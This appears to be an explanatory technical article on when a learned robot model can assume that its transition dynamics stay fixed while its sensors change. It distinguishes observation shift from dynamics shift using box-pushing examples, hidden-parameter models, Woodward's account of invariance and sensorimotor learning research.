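# Environmental invariants and deployment shift: when a learned model's assumption of stable dynamics can be trusted

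## Models, sensors and dynamics: the basic terms

Suppose a robot arm learns from data to push a box to a mark on a table while a camera films the scene. It then operates under different conditions. If someone has moved the camera half a metre to the left, the box slides exactly as it did before, but every image of it looks different. If the camera stays put and someone tapes a weight inside the box, off to one side, the images look the same, but a push that used to send the box straight ahead makes it turn.

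Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) tested the second case in *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, using a real robot arm with one camera beside the table and another on the wrist. A controller that had succeeded in most runs failed in every run after a hidden weight moved the box's centre of mass to the right.

Designers often assume that only the sensors will change and that the world will behave as before. For example, they prepare for the camera to be moved but assume that nobody has touched the box. They are assuming an environmental invariant, which is a relation in the environment that stays the same under a stated class of changes. To say when this assumption holds, we first need to distinguish several things that people commonly group together as "the environment".

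### States, actions and observations

Design time is the period when people specify, train and test a system before using it. Deployment is the use of the finished system, whether or not the conditions are those they built it for.

The terms for what happens in either period come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a numerical score. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, divide the world into an agent, which selects actions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the environment is in a state s and the agent takes an action a, such as a small movement of the arm's gripper. The environment then moves to a new state s' and returns a reward r, the score for that step. The transition dynamics, P(s' | s, a), specify the probability of each next state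 given the current state and action.

The rule only works if the state has the Markov property, meaning that it includes everything about the past that affects the future. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. For example, if the box is still sliding when the next step begins, the state has to include its speed as well as its position.

The weight taped into the box affects where the box goes, so strictly it belongs in the state too. On that reading, the robot started from a state it had not met before, and the dynamics stayed the same. That description is consistent with the physics, but Suliga and colleagues follow a common convention in robotics and leave such quantities out of the state. Friction and centre of mass are then hidden parameters, which affect the dynamics but which no sensor measures directly. A change in one of them counts as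 a dynamics shift, meaning a change in P(s' | s, a) between design time and deployment. The convention is useful because it separates what varies from moment to moment, such as the box's position, from what stays fixed for a whole run but may differ in the next building.

Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. For a robot, that normally includes the motors, the linkages and the sensing hardware, so a camera on its stand is part of the environment, as is the table. On this usage, a designer who promises that "the environment will stay the same", meaning that the box will slide as before, has also promised that nobody will move the camera.

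To keep the two promises apart we need the observation o, the sensor readings that the agent actually has to work with, and the observation map P(o | s), the rule by which a state produces those readings. A moved camera is an observation shift: the same state now gives a different image. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave the classic treatment, using a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots a turn and sometimes has readings in which a corridor looks like a corner. Since one reading can fit several places, their robot keeps a belief state, a probability for every state it might be in. After each action and reading it updates that belief:

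new belief in s' ∝ P(o | s') × Σ P(s' | s, a) × old belief in s

The sum is over all states s the robot might have been in. The observation map and the transition dynamics are both factors in this product, so an error in either makes the result wrong.

Their smallest example has four squares in a row, with a goal on the third. The other three look the same to the robot. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and the robot stays put if a wall blocks it. The robot starts out believing it is equally likely to be on any of the three blank squares, then moves east once and finds no goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth.

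If the floor becomes slippery and a move goes the intended way only half the time, the correct probabilities are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. A robot that still assumes moves go the intended way with probability 0.9 assigns only 0.10 to the square where it most likely stands, and no sensor reading so far has looked odd.

### Policies and world models

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions from its observations. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two main types in current robotics. The first is a fairly small network for a single task. The second is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Both types commonly output a chunk of several actions at a time.

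A world model predicts the results of an action. Hou and colleagues note that researchers apply the term loosely to video generators, predictors of abstract states and predictive structure inside a large policy. Their own definition covers only models whose predictions vary with the robot's actions in a way that helps the robot decide what to do. A model that generates a convincing video of a sliding box would not qualify if the video were the same whichever way the gripper pushed. The formal definition in *OpenWorldLib* (2026) has three components: a transition model, an observation model and a reward model.

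Learned models often don't separate these parts so cleanly. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) starts from the history h of observations and actions so far. The model compresses this history into a latent state z = φ(h), its internal summary of the state, and learns a rule P(z' | z, a) for how that summary evolves. This rule resembles the transition dynamics P(s' | s, a), but it also depends on how the state is observed. The latent state comes from images, so the learned rule can go wrong because the box behaves differently or because it looks different on camera. The rule may therefore fail even if P(s' | s, a) stays fixed.

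In the model that Suliga and colleagues used, for example, an encoder divides each camera image into a 14-by-14 grid and describes every patch with 1,280 numbers. A second network takes those numbers, the arm's current pose and a proposed action, and predicts the numbers for the next image. To choose a movement, the controller samples many actions, runs the prediction for each and ranks them by how close the predicted numbers are to those of a picture of the goal. It narrows the sample once, carries out the resulting action and takes new images. This is a closed loop because each action depends on sensor readings and changes later ones. The model has no labelled entry for the mass of the box, and any information the network has learned about mass and friction is stored somewhere in its weights.

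A latent state can also be good for prediction but bad for control. In Kim's example, two histories can lead to the same forecast of future observations but call for different actions, if compressing them discards a distinction that affects the reward. Accurate prediction at design time is therefore weaker evidence about deployment than it seems, even if the world hasn't changed.

### Five parts of one step

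Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write a single step of interaction as a product of five parts:

P(s, o, a, s', r) = P(s) × P(o | s) × P(a | s, o) × P(s' | s, a) × P(r | s, a, s')

In order, these are the initial state, the observation map, the policy as implemented, the transition dynamics and the reward. The state is a separate part only at the start of a run, because each later state results from the previous step.

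Probability theory allows a product of this general form for any five quantities. The assumption here is that the last two factors do not depend on o. Once the state and the action are given, the image has no further bearing on where the box goes or what score the push earns. Moving the camera therefore affects the box only by changing the robot's actions, though this indirect effect matters a good deal in a closed loop.

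The third part needs a word too. It is the policy *as implemented* because the same trained network can choose differently on different hardware. In the box task, each part can change while the rules for the other four stay as they were:

| Part | A change in this part alone |
|---|---|
| Initial state | The box starts each run at the far edge of the table |
| Observation map | Someone moves the camera |
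| Policy as implemented | Engineers round off the network's numbers to fit a cheaper chip |
| Transition dynamics | Someone hides a weight in the box |
| Reward | The operator begins to deduct points for a crooked push |

"Distribution shift" usually means a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the data it later meets. Wibowo and colleagues define it as a difference between the whole joint distribution before and after, and they show that such a difference requires a change in at least one of the five generating rules. A change in any row of the table can produce it, so knowing that a robot "failed under distribution shift" gives almost no information about whether its camera or its box caused the failure.

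This definition of shift is narrower than common usage because it covers only changes in the rules that govern the environment. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule keep producing new images without causing a shift, but a shift occurs if they start moving two cells per step. A policy that improves with practice and so reaches unfamiliar places does not cause a shift either. Many researchers who train policies on fixed datasets use the term for this kind of gap in coverage, even though the world has not changed.

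### Before deployment or during operation

The same change can also happen at different times. Wibowo and colleagues call the regime out-of-distribution when conditions differ between training and use, and non-stationary when they change during ongoing interaction. In a combined regime, both happen. The literature has tended to treat the first two as separate problems. A moved camera can belong to any of the three regimes, so a full description of a shift states both which part changed and when.

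For a robot, the timing of a shift matters in practice. If someone moves the camera overnight, the arm has the new view from its first image. If someone knocks the camera while the arm is pushing an object, the arm is already following a path based on the old view and may still have several queued actions to carry out. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect in simulation by running each task twice. The actions were identical until the gripper neared its object, and then one thing changed in the second run only. In the camera events, the view jumps but the objects still follow the simulator's dynamics, so these are a clean case of observation shift during operation. Over all eight types of event, each of the fourteen policies tested succeeded less often.

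### Robust to what?

A method that copes with a change in one of the five parts may not cope with a change in another, so it is worth tracking the parts separately. Wibowo and colleagues found this when they re-sorted published results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark of visual changes. In the clearest example, two methods of learning from images, PIE-G and SGQN, switched rank in tests with a simulated robot hand. When the testers drastically recoloured the scene, PIE-G lost about 30% of its training performance and SGQN about 64%. When they drastically changed the camera view, PIE-G lost about 81% and SGQN about 43%. The percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training figures off published graphs, but the methods also switch rank in the raw scores.

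Their own experiment used a 30-by-30 grid in which three standard learning algorithms kept learning after a change at episode 250 of 400. On an adaptation scale from 0 to 1, DQN scored 0.84 and PPO 0.39 when the obstacles began to move. When the agent's view shifted by one cell, PPO scored 0.73 and DQN 0.53. This evidence is weaker because there were only five runs per condition, with a wide scatter. PPO's success rate was also still well below DQN's when the change came, so part of its apparent recovery may be ordinary learning.

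*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with many more methods. Among those that learn by continued interaction, one that randomises physical parameters during training performed best under changed dynamics, and one that trains against corrupted observations performed best under changed observations, as intended. Across all the methods, however, the type of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict which type it handled best.

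Wibowo and colleagues also sorted eleven published studies by the part that each had changed. None had tested a changed observation map or a changed policy implementation. This is limited evidence of a wider gap, because they picked the studies as illustrations, and both RL-ViGen and *RobustRLlib* do test altered observations. The count also depends on how the studies are classified. One of the eleven trained on some background colours and tested on others. Wibowo and colleagues class this as a change to the initial state, because the scene differs but the camera does not. Chen and colleagues hold that changes of colour, lighting and camera act mainly through observation, so they would class it as a change to the observation map. The advice to say which part a test changed still holds, since a good score under a hidden weight is no evidence about performance with a moved camera.

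In all these experiments, the experimenters knew where they had made the change, but outside the laboratory nobody may know. Wibowo and colleagues imagine a robot that starts on the left 70% of the time, with a camera that shows its true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera image is mirrored, so the robot still appears on the left in 70% of first images. Both the starting positions and the camera have changed, but the change can't be seen in the images until the robot moves and its movements appear reversed.

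A single fault can also affect two parts. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) describes a joint sensor with a misplaced zero, which shifts both the position the arm moves to and the position it reports. The joint readings look the same as they did in training, and only the camera images show evidence of the error. A quantity is called identifiable if enough of the available data would determine it, and this error is not identifiable from the joint readings alone. The designer of a learned model therefore has to ask when, and on what evidence, to trust the assumption that only the observation map will change and the transition dynamics will stay as they were at design time.

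## What an environmental invariant is

An environmental invariant is a relation stated together with the class of changes under which it holds and its tolerance. For example, nobody can check a promise that "the box will slide as before" without knowing which relation between push and motion will hold, what can change without breaking it, and how closely it has to hold. If any of these is missing, two engineers can accept the same promise and then disagree about whether a slightly sticky table breaks it.

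### Relation, changes and tolerance

Philosophers of science are familiar with the idea that a relation is invariant only under certain changes. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalisation invariant if it would continue to hold as other conditions change. The range of changes under which it holds is its "domain of invariance". Woodward borrows an example from econometrics, in which a driver on a flat, dry road measures how a car's top speed depends on the pressure on the accelerator. The measured relation is accurate enough to drive by, but it stops being accurate on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic has cleaned the spark plugs. The laws of thermodynamics and friction that explain the engine hold in all those conditions.

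Like the accelerator rule, a learned model of box pushing fits the conditions that produced its data, but we still need to know how far beyond them it holds. Some experimenters specify the class of changes explicitly. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) uses a slider that sets a weight at any of 11 equally spaced positions, with box-pushing demonstrations collected at five positions and the robot tested at all 11. Anyone can tell whether a new weight position belongs to that class, whereas "any reasonable load" would leave room for argument.

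Machine learning has a standard formula for invariance, which *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) gives in a general form. Written for transition dynamics, it is

P_e(s' | s, a) = P(s' | s, a) for every environment e in a set E

The equation states the relation and E is the class of changes, but the equals sign leaves no tolerance at all. No real table would pass. Even on one table, nominally identical pushes have different results, which is why *A probabilistic data-driven model for planar pushing* (2017) models the spread of outcomes as well as the expected one. A usable definition therefore compares whole distributions and allows a gap:

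D(P_e(· | s, a), P_0(· | s, a)) ≤ τ for every e in E

Here P_0 is the rule at design time and τ is the tolerance. D measures how far apart two distributions are, for example by the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. A sensible τ depends on the task. A box that has to stop within a centimetre of a mark needs a smaller τ than a box that only has to clear a doorway.

Designers seldom write any of this down. In *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, Horswill examined Polly, a robot that gave simple tours of the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. Its program traced each column of the camera image upwards until it reached a textured pixel, then steered towards the side with the taller untextured region. This works if the carpet looks plain and the obstacles look textured and rest on the floor. The program did not represent these conditions explicitly, but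 Horswill recovered them by deriving it from a slower, more general method, one simplification at a time, and noting what each required. An engineer taking Polly to a building with patterned carpet would know to replace the texture test and keep the rest. A network trained on recorded pushes has no such derivation, so its designer has to find the conditions in other ways.

### Stationarity, symmetry and coincidence

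Stationarity is easily confused with invariance. In probability theory, as Wibowo and colleagues explain, a process is strictly stationary if its joint probabilities stay the same when all times are shifted by the same amount. A box moving across a table is not strictly stationary, because its position keeps changing. Reinforcement learning usually requires only that the rule P(s' | s, a) not depend on time. This is an invariant whose class of changes contains only the passage of time. If a warehouse kept the same dry concrete floor for ten years, stationary data from those years would not show how boxes slide after someone varnishes it.

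A symmetry holds between two situations in one environment, while the invariants that matter for deployment hold for one situation across two environments, such as this month's table and next month's. On a level, uniform table, for example, moving the box, the gripper and the goal together by half a metre doesn't change how the box responds. Woodward counts symmetries as a kind of invariance, and physicists expect fundamental laws to have them, but a response can stay the same over time without being symmetric. A box with a weight taped inside its right-hand edge turns by different amounts when pushed 2 cm to the left or right of its middle, and it may keep responding that way for years.

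There are also quantities that never varied in the data. Woodward's example of an accidental generalization is that every coin in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 was a dime. Even this holds under some changes, since it would have stayed true if Mars had been somewhere else. But it would have become false if someone had put a penny in the pocket. Woodward therefore asks whether a relation still holds when the things it relates are changed. If every box in the training data weighed 2 kg, the rule "this push moves the box 10 cm" can fit all the data, but the data contain no evidence about a 4 kg box.

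### How easily different invariants break

Woodward has a strict test for ranking two relations by how invariant they are. The laws behind the engine are more invariant than the accelerator rule if every change that breaks the laws also breaks the rule, and some changes break only the rule. Woodward acknowledges that the test often gives no answer. For example, it can't rank the friction of a warehouse floor against the layout of the shelves, because a spill changes only the friction and moving a shelf changes only the layout.

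The ranking below is therefore a rule of thumb for how easily each kind of invariant usually breaks, starting with the hardest to break.

| Kind of invariant | In the box task | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law | How force and torque produce motion | Nothing that happens in a building |
| Body and material parameters | The box's mass, the friction under it, the grip of the gripper | A new load, a spill, wear |
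| Layout | The space between the box and the goal is clear | Someone moves the furniture |
| Conventions and infrastructure | Yellow tape marks the goal | A manager changes the markings |
| Behaviour of other agents | The operator sets the box down square | The operator finds that the robot copes with crooked boxes |

Physical law belongs at the top, but many formulas that engineers use as laws are approximations that hold in a smaller domain. Woodward compares the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation, which still holds in some conditions where attraction between molecules makes the ideal gas law fail. Simulated friction also has limits. Suliga and colleagues ran one test, with a cloth under half of the box's track, only on the real robot because their simulator could not reproduce the surface faithfully, even though the laws of mechanics still held there.

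People can change their behaviour *because* someone has begun to rely on it. Woodward's example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. According to an influential criticism, if a government raises inflation to create jobs, the relation will soon disappear because employers and workers come to expect the higher prices. Friction can't fail in this way, because a table doesn't form expectations about the robot.

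The middle of the ranking is less secure. Gripper wear changes a body parameter, which ranks fairly high, yet the wear is certain to happen because the robot's own work causes it. The wear is also gradual, so each day's grip may be within tolerance of the previous day's while the grip after a year is far outside the tolerance set at design time. The grip therefore has to be compared with its value at design time, and the class of changes should include an amount of use, such as a number of grasps.

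A wet floor is a bigger problem for the ranking. Friction is a material parameter, so it should be harder to change than the layout, but a spilled drink can lower it in a second, while the shelves stay in place for years. The water may also reflect the ceiling lights and change the camera image, which would make the spill an observation shift as well.

When a road crew repaints a road, the tyres grip much as before, but the traffic moves differently because drivers follow the lines. When a convention like this changes, the behaviour of other agents changes too. Such changes are rare at any one place. *Trust, but Verify* (2022), a paper on detecting out-of-date maps for self-driving cars, divided cities into squares 30 metres across. Of the squares that the fleet visited at least five times in five months, between 0.07% and 0.68% had a change to lanes or crosswalks, depending on the city.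 Boxes in a warehouse differ in weight far more often than that. But a car crosses many squares, and the chance of meeting a changed one at any given moment was about 1 in 18,000, high enough that a large fleet would meet them regularly.

Physical law stays at the top of the ranking despite these cases. For everything below it, a designer who can find out how often a condition changes, such as how often the floor gets wet, should use that figure instead of the ranking.

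### The box in numbers

In a simple example, a steady 10 N force pushes a stationary 2 kg box, 20 cm square, for 0.2 seconds. A hidden weight has moved the box's centre of mass, so the line of the push passes 3 cm to one side of that centre. For simplicity, we ignore friction, hold the torque constant as the box turns, and treat the moment of inertia (the box's resistance to turning) as unchanged by the weight.

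moment of inertia = mass × side² / 6 = 2 × 0.2² / 6 ≈ 0.0133 kg m²

torque = force × offset = 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 N m

angular acceleration = 0.3 / 0.0133 ≈ 22.5 rad/s²

angle turned = ½ × 22.5 × 0.2² = 0.45 rad ≈ 26°

A centred push has zero offset, so the torque and the angle are zero. The centre of mass travels 10 cm in both cases. On a real table the movements would be smaller, since a coefficient of friction of 0.3 would cancel about 6 N of the push, but still only the off-centre push would rotate the object.

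The same four lines give both answers, so whether "the dynamics changed" depends on which relation a person means. A 10 N push at the middle of this face no longer sends the box straight, but the relation between force, offset and turning still holds exactly.

Class and tolerance depend on each other. Each centimetre of offset adds about 8.6° of turn, so a designer who can accept a turn of 5° has an invariant only for hidden weights that move the centre of mass by less than about 6 mm.

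### Hidden parameters

The offset is a hidden parameter, and including it in the rule makes the rule invariant again. In *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) wrote the dynamics as P(s' | s, a, θ), where θ stands for whatever distinguishes one version of a task from another, such as the length of a bat or the amount of liquid in a cup. Each version has its own θ, but the rule is the same for all versions.

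A robot that ignores θ learns an average. If the kind of box that arrives has no bearing on where it starts or how the robot pushes it, that average is

P(s' | s, a) = Σ P(θ) × P(s' | s, a, θ), summed over all values of θ

Suppose one box in five has the 3 cm offset at design time and the rest are centred, so the average turn is about 5°. In deployment, four in five boxes from a new supplier have the offset, and the average rises to 21°. The apparent dynamics have changed a lot, although centred and offset boxes each behave as they did before. The average was also a poor predictor even at design time, because each box turns either 26° or not at all.

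*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) uses a model in which each environment adds its own constant to the outcome, so no summary of the visible inputs can make the outcome's distribution the same in every environment. A designer can still average over the environments to get one usable prediction, but that prediction is not an invariant.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris measured how much including θ helps in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole. They varied the pole's mass and length, trained on seven combinations, and then supplied 50 data points from each test combination. One comparison model pooled all the training data as if it came from a single pole. Its mean squared error for the change in the pole's angular velocity was six times that of the model with hidden parameters. The two models did about equally well on the changes in the cart's position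 and the pole's angle. Those changes follow from the current velocities, whatever the pole weighs, so this part of the dynamics was invariant without θ.

The drawback is that the robot has to infer θ, usually by acting. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), a robot has to use a fan to land a domino in a target patch without knowing the wind force or the masses of its two dominoes. It blew one gust at each domino, and only one moved, so the mass of the other remained uncertain. The robot still predicted that the domino that hadn't moved would slide 10.1 cm, give or take 2.3 cm, and it slid 9.9 cm. While θ remains uncertain, the robot can only use another average, this time weighted by its current belief about θ, as *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes.

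The approach also works outside physics. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *T2-z*, gave a world model an extra input of 32 numbers without specifying what they should represent. In a new environment, they froze the model and adjusted only these numbers until its predictions matched one or two trial interactions. The hidden factors included friction, gravity and mass, but also an arbitrary rule for which actions turn a light on. Across simulated and real tasks, the share of chosen actions that succeeded rose from 34% to 73%.

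The original framework also assumes that θ stays fixed throughout a task and that the robot gets a signal when θ changes. A person who picks up a new bat knows that it is new, but a robot may get no signal when someone swaps the contents of a box. *Hidden Parameter Recurrent State Space Models For Changing Dynamics Scenarios* (2022) relaxes the first assumption slightly, requiring θ to be constant only over short stretches. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) drops that assumption and tries to detect changes during the task.

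If θ may stand for anything, then P(s' | s, a, θ) is invariant by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim of invariance can be tested only if the designer says in advance what θ covers. If θ is the position of the centre of mass, the rule covers a hidden weight but not the cloth that Suliga and colleagues laid under half of the track, which makes friction uneven across the box. A designer who responds by adding friction to θ has stated a new invariant that covers a wider class of changes, and tests of the old invariant are not enough to support it.

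### Three claims in one phrase

People who call a robot's dynamics "stable" may mean that the world's rule has not changed, that the model's estimate of that rule is accurate wherever the robot will go, or that the closed loop still completes the task. Each of these can be true while another is false.

A model can be inaccurate even when the world has not changed, because the robot may encounter situations its training data does not cover. For example, a robot that trained in the middle of a table may push a box over the edge, where the box tips and falls under the same mechanics as before.

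Even a capable system can have gaps of this kind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a fully observed environment whose rule never changes, an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of that rule. The paper also bounds the model's error. For an agent that does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1 for an event with probability 0.5 and at most 0.02 for an event with probability 0.01. The agent's model could therefore treat a rare but important event, such as a box tipping over, as impossible without contradicting the theorem.

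A model can also remain accurate after the world has changed, for instance if the spill is in an aisle the robot never enters. If the model was within ε of the true rule for a given state and action at design time, and the rule has since changed by no more than τ, the model is within ε + τ of the new rule. An environmental invariant limits only τ, since ε depends on the data and the training.

Whether the closed loop works is another separate question, because feedback can correct errors as they arise. In *PushMimic* (2026), a humanoid robot pushed a box up a sloping treadmill while experimenters added weights, raising the box's mass from 10 kg to 15 kg and then 19 kg. The robot adapted its posture and kept pushing. In the cart-and-pole simulation, the pole's mass and length changed how it fell, but the best response was always to move the cart in the direction of the fall.

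The loop can also fail because it is too slow, even when the rule is unchanged and the model is accurate. On the real arm that Suliga and colleagues used, each control step took about 28 seconds. That is acceptable for a box that lies still between pushes, but a ball would have rolled away before the arm acted.

Horswill defines an agent's habitat as the set of environments in which it works, and notes that the conditions his analysis uncovers may be stricter than the agent needs. So if a robot succeeds in a new building, the building is in its habitat, but its designers' assumption about the dynamics may still be false there.

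## The case for assuming that the world stays fixed when sensors change

A designer who replaces a robot's camera usually keeps what the robot has learned about pushing boxes. The case for doing so has four premises.

1. The sensors and the rest of the environment are separate mechanisms, so either can change without the other.
2. The new sensors still reveal the parts of the state that matter for the task.
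3. Someone can calibrate the new observation map, or the robot can learn it.
4. The new sensors do not change the motion in some other way, such as through their weight, through delay or through how people behave around the robot.

If all four premises are true, the transition dynamics are the same as at design time, and the robot can keep using its model of them once it can translate the new readings. The first premise is only that a sensor *can* change alone, while the fourth is that this particular replacement changed nothing else.

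### Are the sensors a separate mechanism?

The usual support for the first premise is the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, hold that a system's variables come from "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". One of their examples is the average temperature at weather stations, which depends on altitude. Austria and Switzerland have stations at different altitudes, so their data may look different. But the rule for predicting temperature from altitude should be nearly the same in both countries, because the physics is the same. The rule for predicting altitude from temperature does not carry over, because it also depends on how many stations each country has at each altitude.

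It therefore matters that we split the process in order from cause to effect. In the box task, this split gives the observation map and the transition dynamics, and moving the camera should change only the observation map. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that human vision depends on a similar assumption. When we walk around an object, our view of it changes, but we assume the object itself stays the same. This lets us judge its three-dimensional shape even with one eye.

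Citing the principle doesn't prove that the dynamics stay fixed, though. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three formal frameworks, derives the principle from two assumptions, one of which is autonomy, meaning that a mechanism stays the same when others change. A designer who uses the principle to show that the dynamics stayed fixed when a camera changed has therefore assumed the conclusion. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, adds that causal reasoning needs stronger assumptions as its questions become more ambitious, and that many of these assumptions can't be tested directly.

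A better reason to believe the premise is that people build equipment so that one part can be changed without affecting the others. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) observes that we give devices such as light switches simple controls that act on one thing at a time. Similarly, loosening a camera bracket moves the camera but not the table. An engineer can check whether this is true of a particular piece of hardware by looking at it.

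Schölkopf and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of independence between mechanisms: changing one should not change another, and knowing one should not give information about another. The second kind can fail when the first holds. Replacing a camera has no effect on friction, but a warehouse may varnish its floor in the same week it buys new cameras. The new cameras are then evidence that the floor has changed, although neither change caused the other. *Causality in the human niche* treats hidden common causes as an almost universal problem and recommends experiments to address it. For the warehouse, that means replacing the camera on a day when nothing else changes and repeating the same pushes before and after.

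### Do the new sensors reveal enough?

Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Undo*, state a strict version of the second premise. They assume that there is an "undo map" U for which

old reading = U(new reading), in every state

Such a map exists only if the new reading determines the old one. This holds for an upgrade from greyscale to colour, because a colour determines its grey level, but not for the reverse change. *Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patrol robot with a sharper camera, whose images a program can reduce to the old resolution. The condition is stricter than many tasks need, since a policy that never used colour loses nothing when the camera stops supplying it.

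Older research examined what a system can learn about the world without knowing what its sensors are. In *Is there something out there?* (2003), Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal showed that a simulated organism can find the number of dimensions of physical space from the relation between its movements and its unlabelled sensor readings. The idea comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who noticed in 1895 that we can cancel some changes in what we sense by moving. If an object moves one metre away and the observer walks one metre after it, the object looks the same size as before, whatever kind of eye the observer has.

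The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, the documentation of a later reimplementation, sets out the steps. The program first discards any reading that stays constant when the surroundings move and the body does not, such as a joint angle. It then counts the independent ways in which the remaining readings vary under three conditions: when only the body moves (m), when only the surroundings move (e), and when both move (b). If body and surroundings always affected the readings differently, b would equal m + e. Any shortfall counts the changes that either of them can produce, which are the changes that a movement can cancel:

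d = m + e − b

*A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated head that turns about three axes, as does each of its two eyes, so m = 9. Three lights slide over a sphere around the head, each with two coordinates, so e = 6. When the head, eyes and lights all move, the sensor readings vary in 12 independent ways, so d = 9 + 6 − 12 = 3. These three dimensions are the rotations of the head, each of which can cancel a matching rotation of all the lights.

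In *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues simulated a more complicated body, a rat's head with eyes, ears and whiskers. A random mixing step scrambled its 90 signals into 300 numbers before the program received them. The count was 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, which is correct for ordinary space, with three directions of movement and three axes of rotation. They also proved that if two sets of sensors carry the same information, exactly the same joint changes to body and surroundings leave all the readings unchanged in both sets.

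This is good evidence that some knowledge of the world does not depend on the sensors that supplied it, but that knowledge is geometric. The count would be six whether the floor was dry or wet, so it gives no support for assuming that a box will still slide as before. The method also needs sensors that register every change in the surroundings while the body is still, and the rat simulation had no delay between a command and its effect on the readings. When Laflaquière and colleagues tested the simplest version, it worked well for movements of up to a millionth of a degree and became steadily less reliable as the movements grew. *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018) argues that readings from outward-facing sensors alone cannot yield a notion of space independent of the surroundings, because those readings depend so heavily on what is there.

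A poorer sensor can also make a policy perform much worse when the world hasn't changed. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, tested policies that receive no images or positions, only their own recent actions and the score for each. In one task, the policy steers a point towards a target, and the score rises as the point gets closer. The policy has to infer its position from how the score changes as it moves. In one dimension, it achieved 98.7% of the best possible score, compared with 99.8% for a policy that received the position directly. In six dimensions, the figures were 57.2% and 99.1%.

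The dynamics were the same for both policies, so the gap comes from what each could observe. A history of readings can supply some of the information missing from a single reading. Byrd and colleagues cite a theorem that 2D + 1 successive readings of one number are enough, in principle, to recover a D-dimensional state. But collecting these readings takes time and requires movements that don't serve the task. Even in two dimensions, their policy needs at least two exploratory moves before it can head for the target. A designer should therefore consider how soon the new sensors reveal the state, as well as whether they ever do.

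### Can the robot learn the new observation map?

If someone moves a camera, an engineer can often measure its new position and correct for it. Other changes have no simple formula, so the robot has to learn the map from data. *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors* (Pierce and Kuipers, 1997) showed that a robot can do this even when it starts with no information about what its sensors measure or what its motors do.

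Their main simulated robot had 24 distance sensors in a ring, a battery gauge and a four-part compass. One distance sensor was stuck at a constant value. The learning program received 29 unlabelled numbers and could send two unlabelled motor signals. It first sent random motor commands for five minutes and compared every pair of sensors. Neighbouring distance sensors usually give similar readings because they point at nearly the same part of the wall. The program linked each sensor to those most like it, which put the 23 working distance sensors into one group and left out everything else, including the broken one.

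The program then gave each sensor in the group a position, placing sensors with similar readings close together. Two dimensions were enough, and the positions formed a ring with a gap where the broken sensor should have been. Using this layout, the program could detect which way a pattern of readings moved across the ring. It tried many motor commands, averaged the movement each produced, and found two main effects, turning and advancing. From these it built more complex behaviours, such as following a wall.

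The robot's learned model of its sensors and motors was also useful in other rooms. After learning in a cluttered room, the robot kept this model in a T-shaped room and only had to relearn its behaviours. It then used those behaviours in an empty room without further learning.

The program failed in other rooms. In a room six metres long and half a metre wide, sensors on opposite sides of the ring often gave similar readings because the two long walls were both close. The program therefore placed opposite sensors near each other, lost the ring shape and identified three basic movements instead of two. In effect, it attributed a property of the room to the sensors. In a circular room, it identified turning and advancing correctly but failed at the next stage. When the robot drove alongside the curved wall, its distance from the wall changed in ways the program could not predict, so it found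 no quantity it could use for steering.

Pierce and Kuipers also assumed that nothing moves unless the robot does and that the robot stops as soon as its motors do. A box that keeps sliding after a push would break that assumption. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later described the 1997 work as solving "a very restricted version" of the problem.

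A robot that already has a working policy has an easier task because it can compare new readings with old ones. In the method of Mahajan and colleagues, the robot performs the same random sequences of actions with the old and new sensors. The program records the average and spread of the old readings at each step, then adjusts the undo map until the translated new readings have the same average and spread at that step. The old policy can then run on the translated readings, and the robot never needs a score in the new setting. The tests included a change from numerical readings to images and a tenfold increase in the number of sensor values. In every task, the method needed less new data than learning from scratch.

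Mahajan and colleagues also proved a guarantee for the case in which the undo map is linear and the value of each action is a linear function of the old readings. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the loss in performance from using the learned map is at most proportional to

√(H × k / (n × λ))

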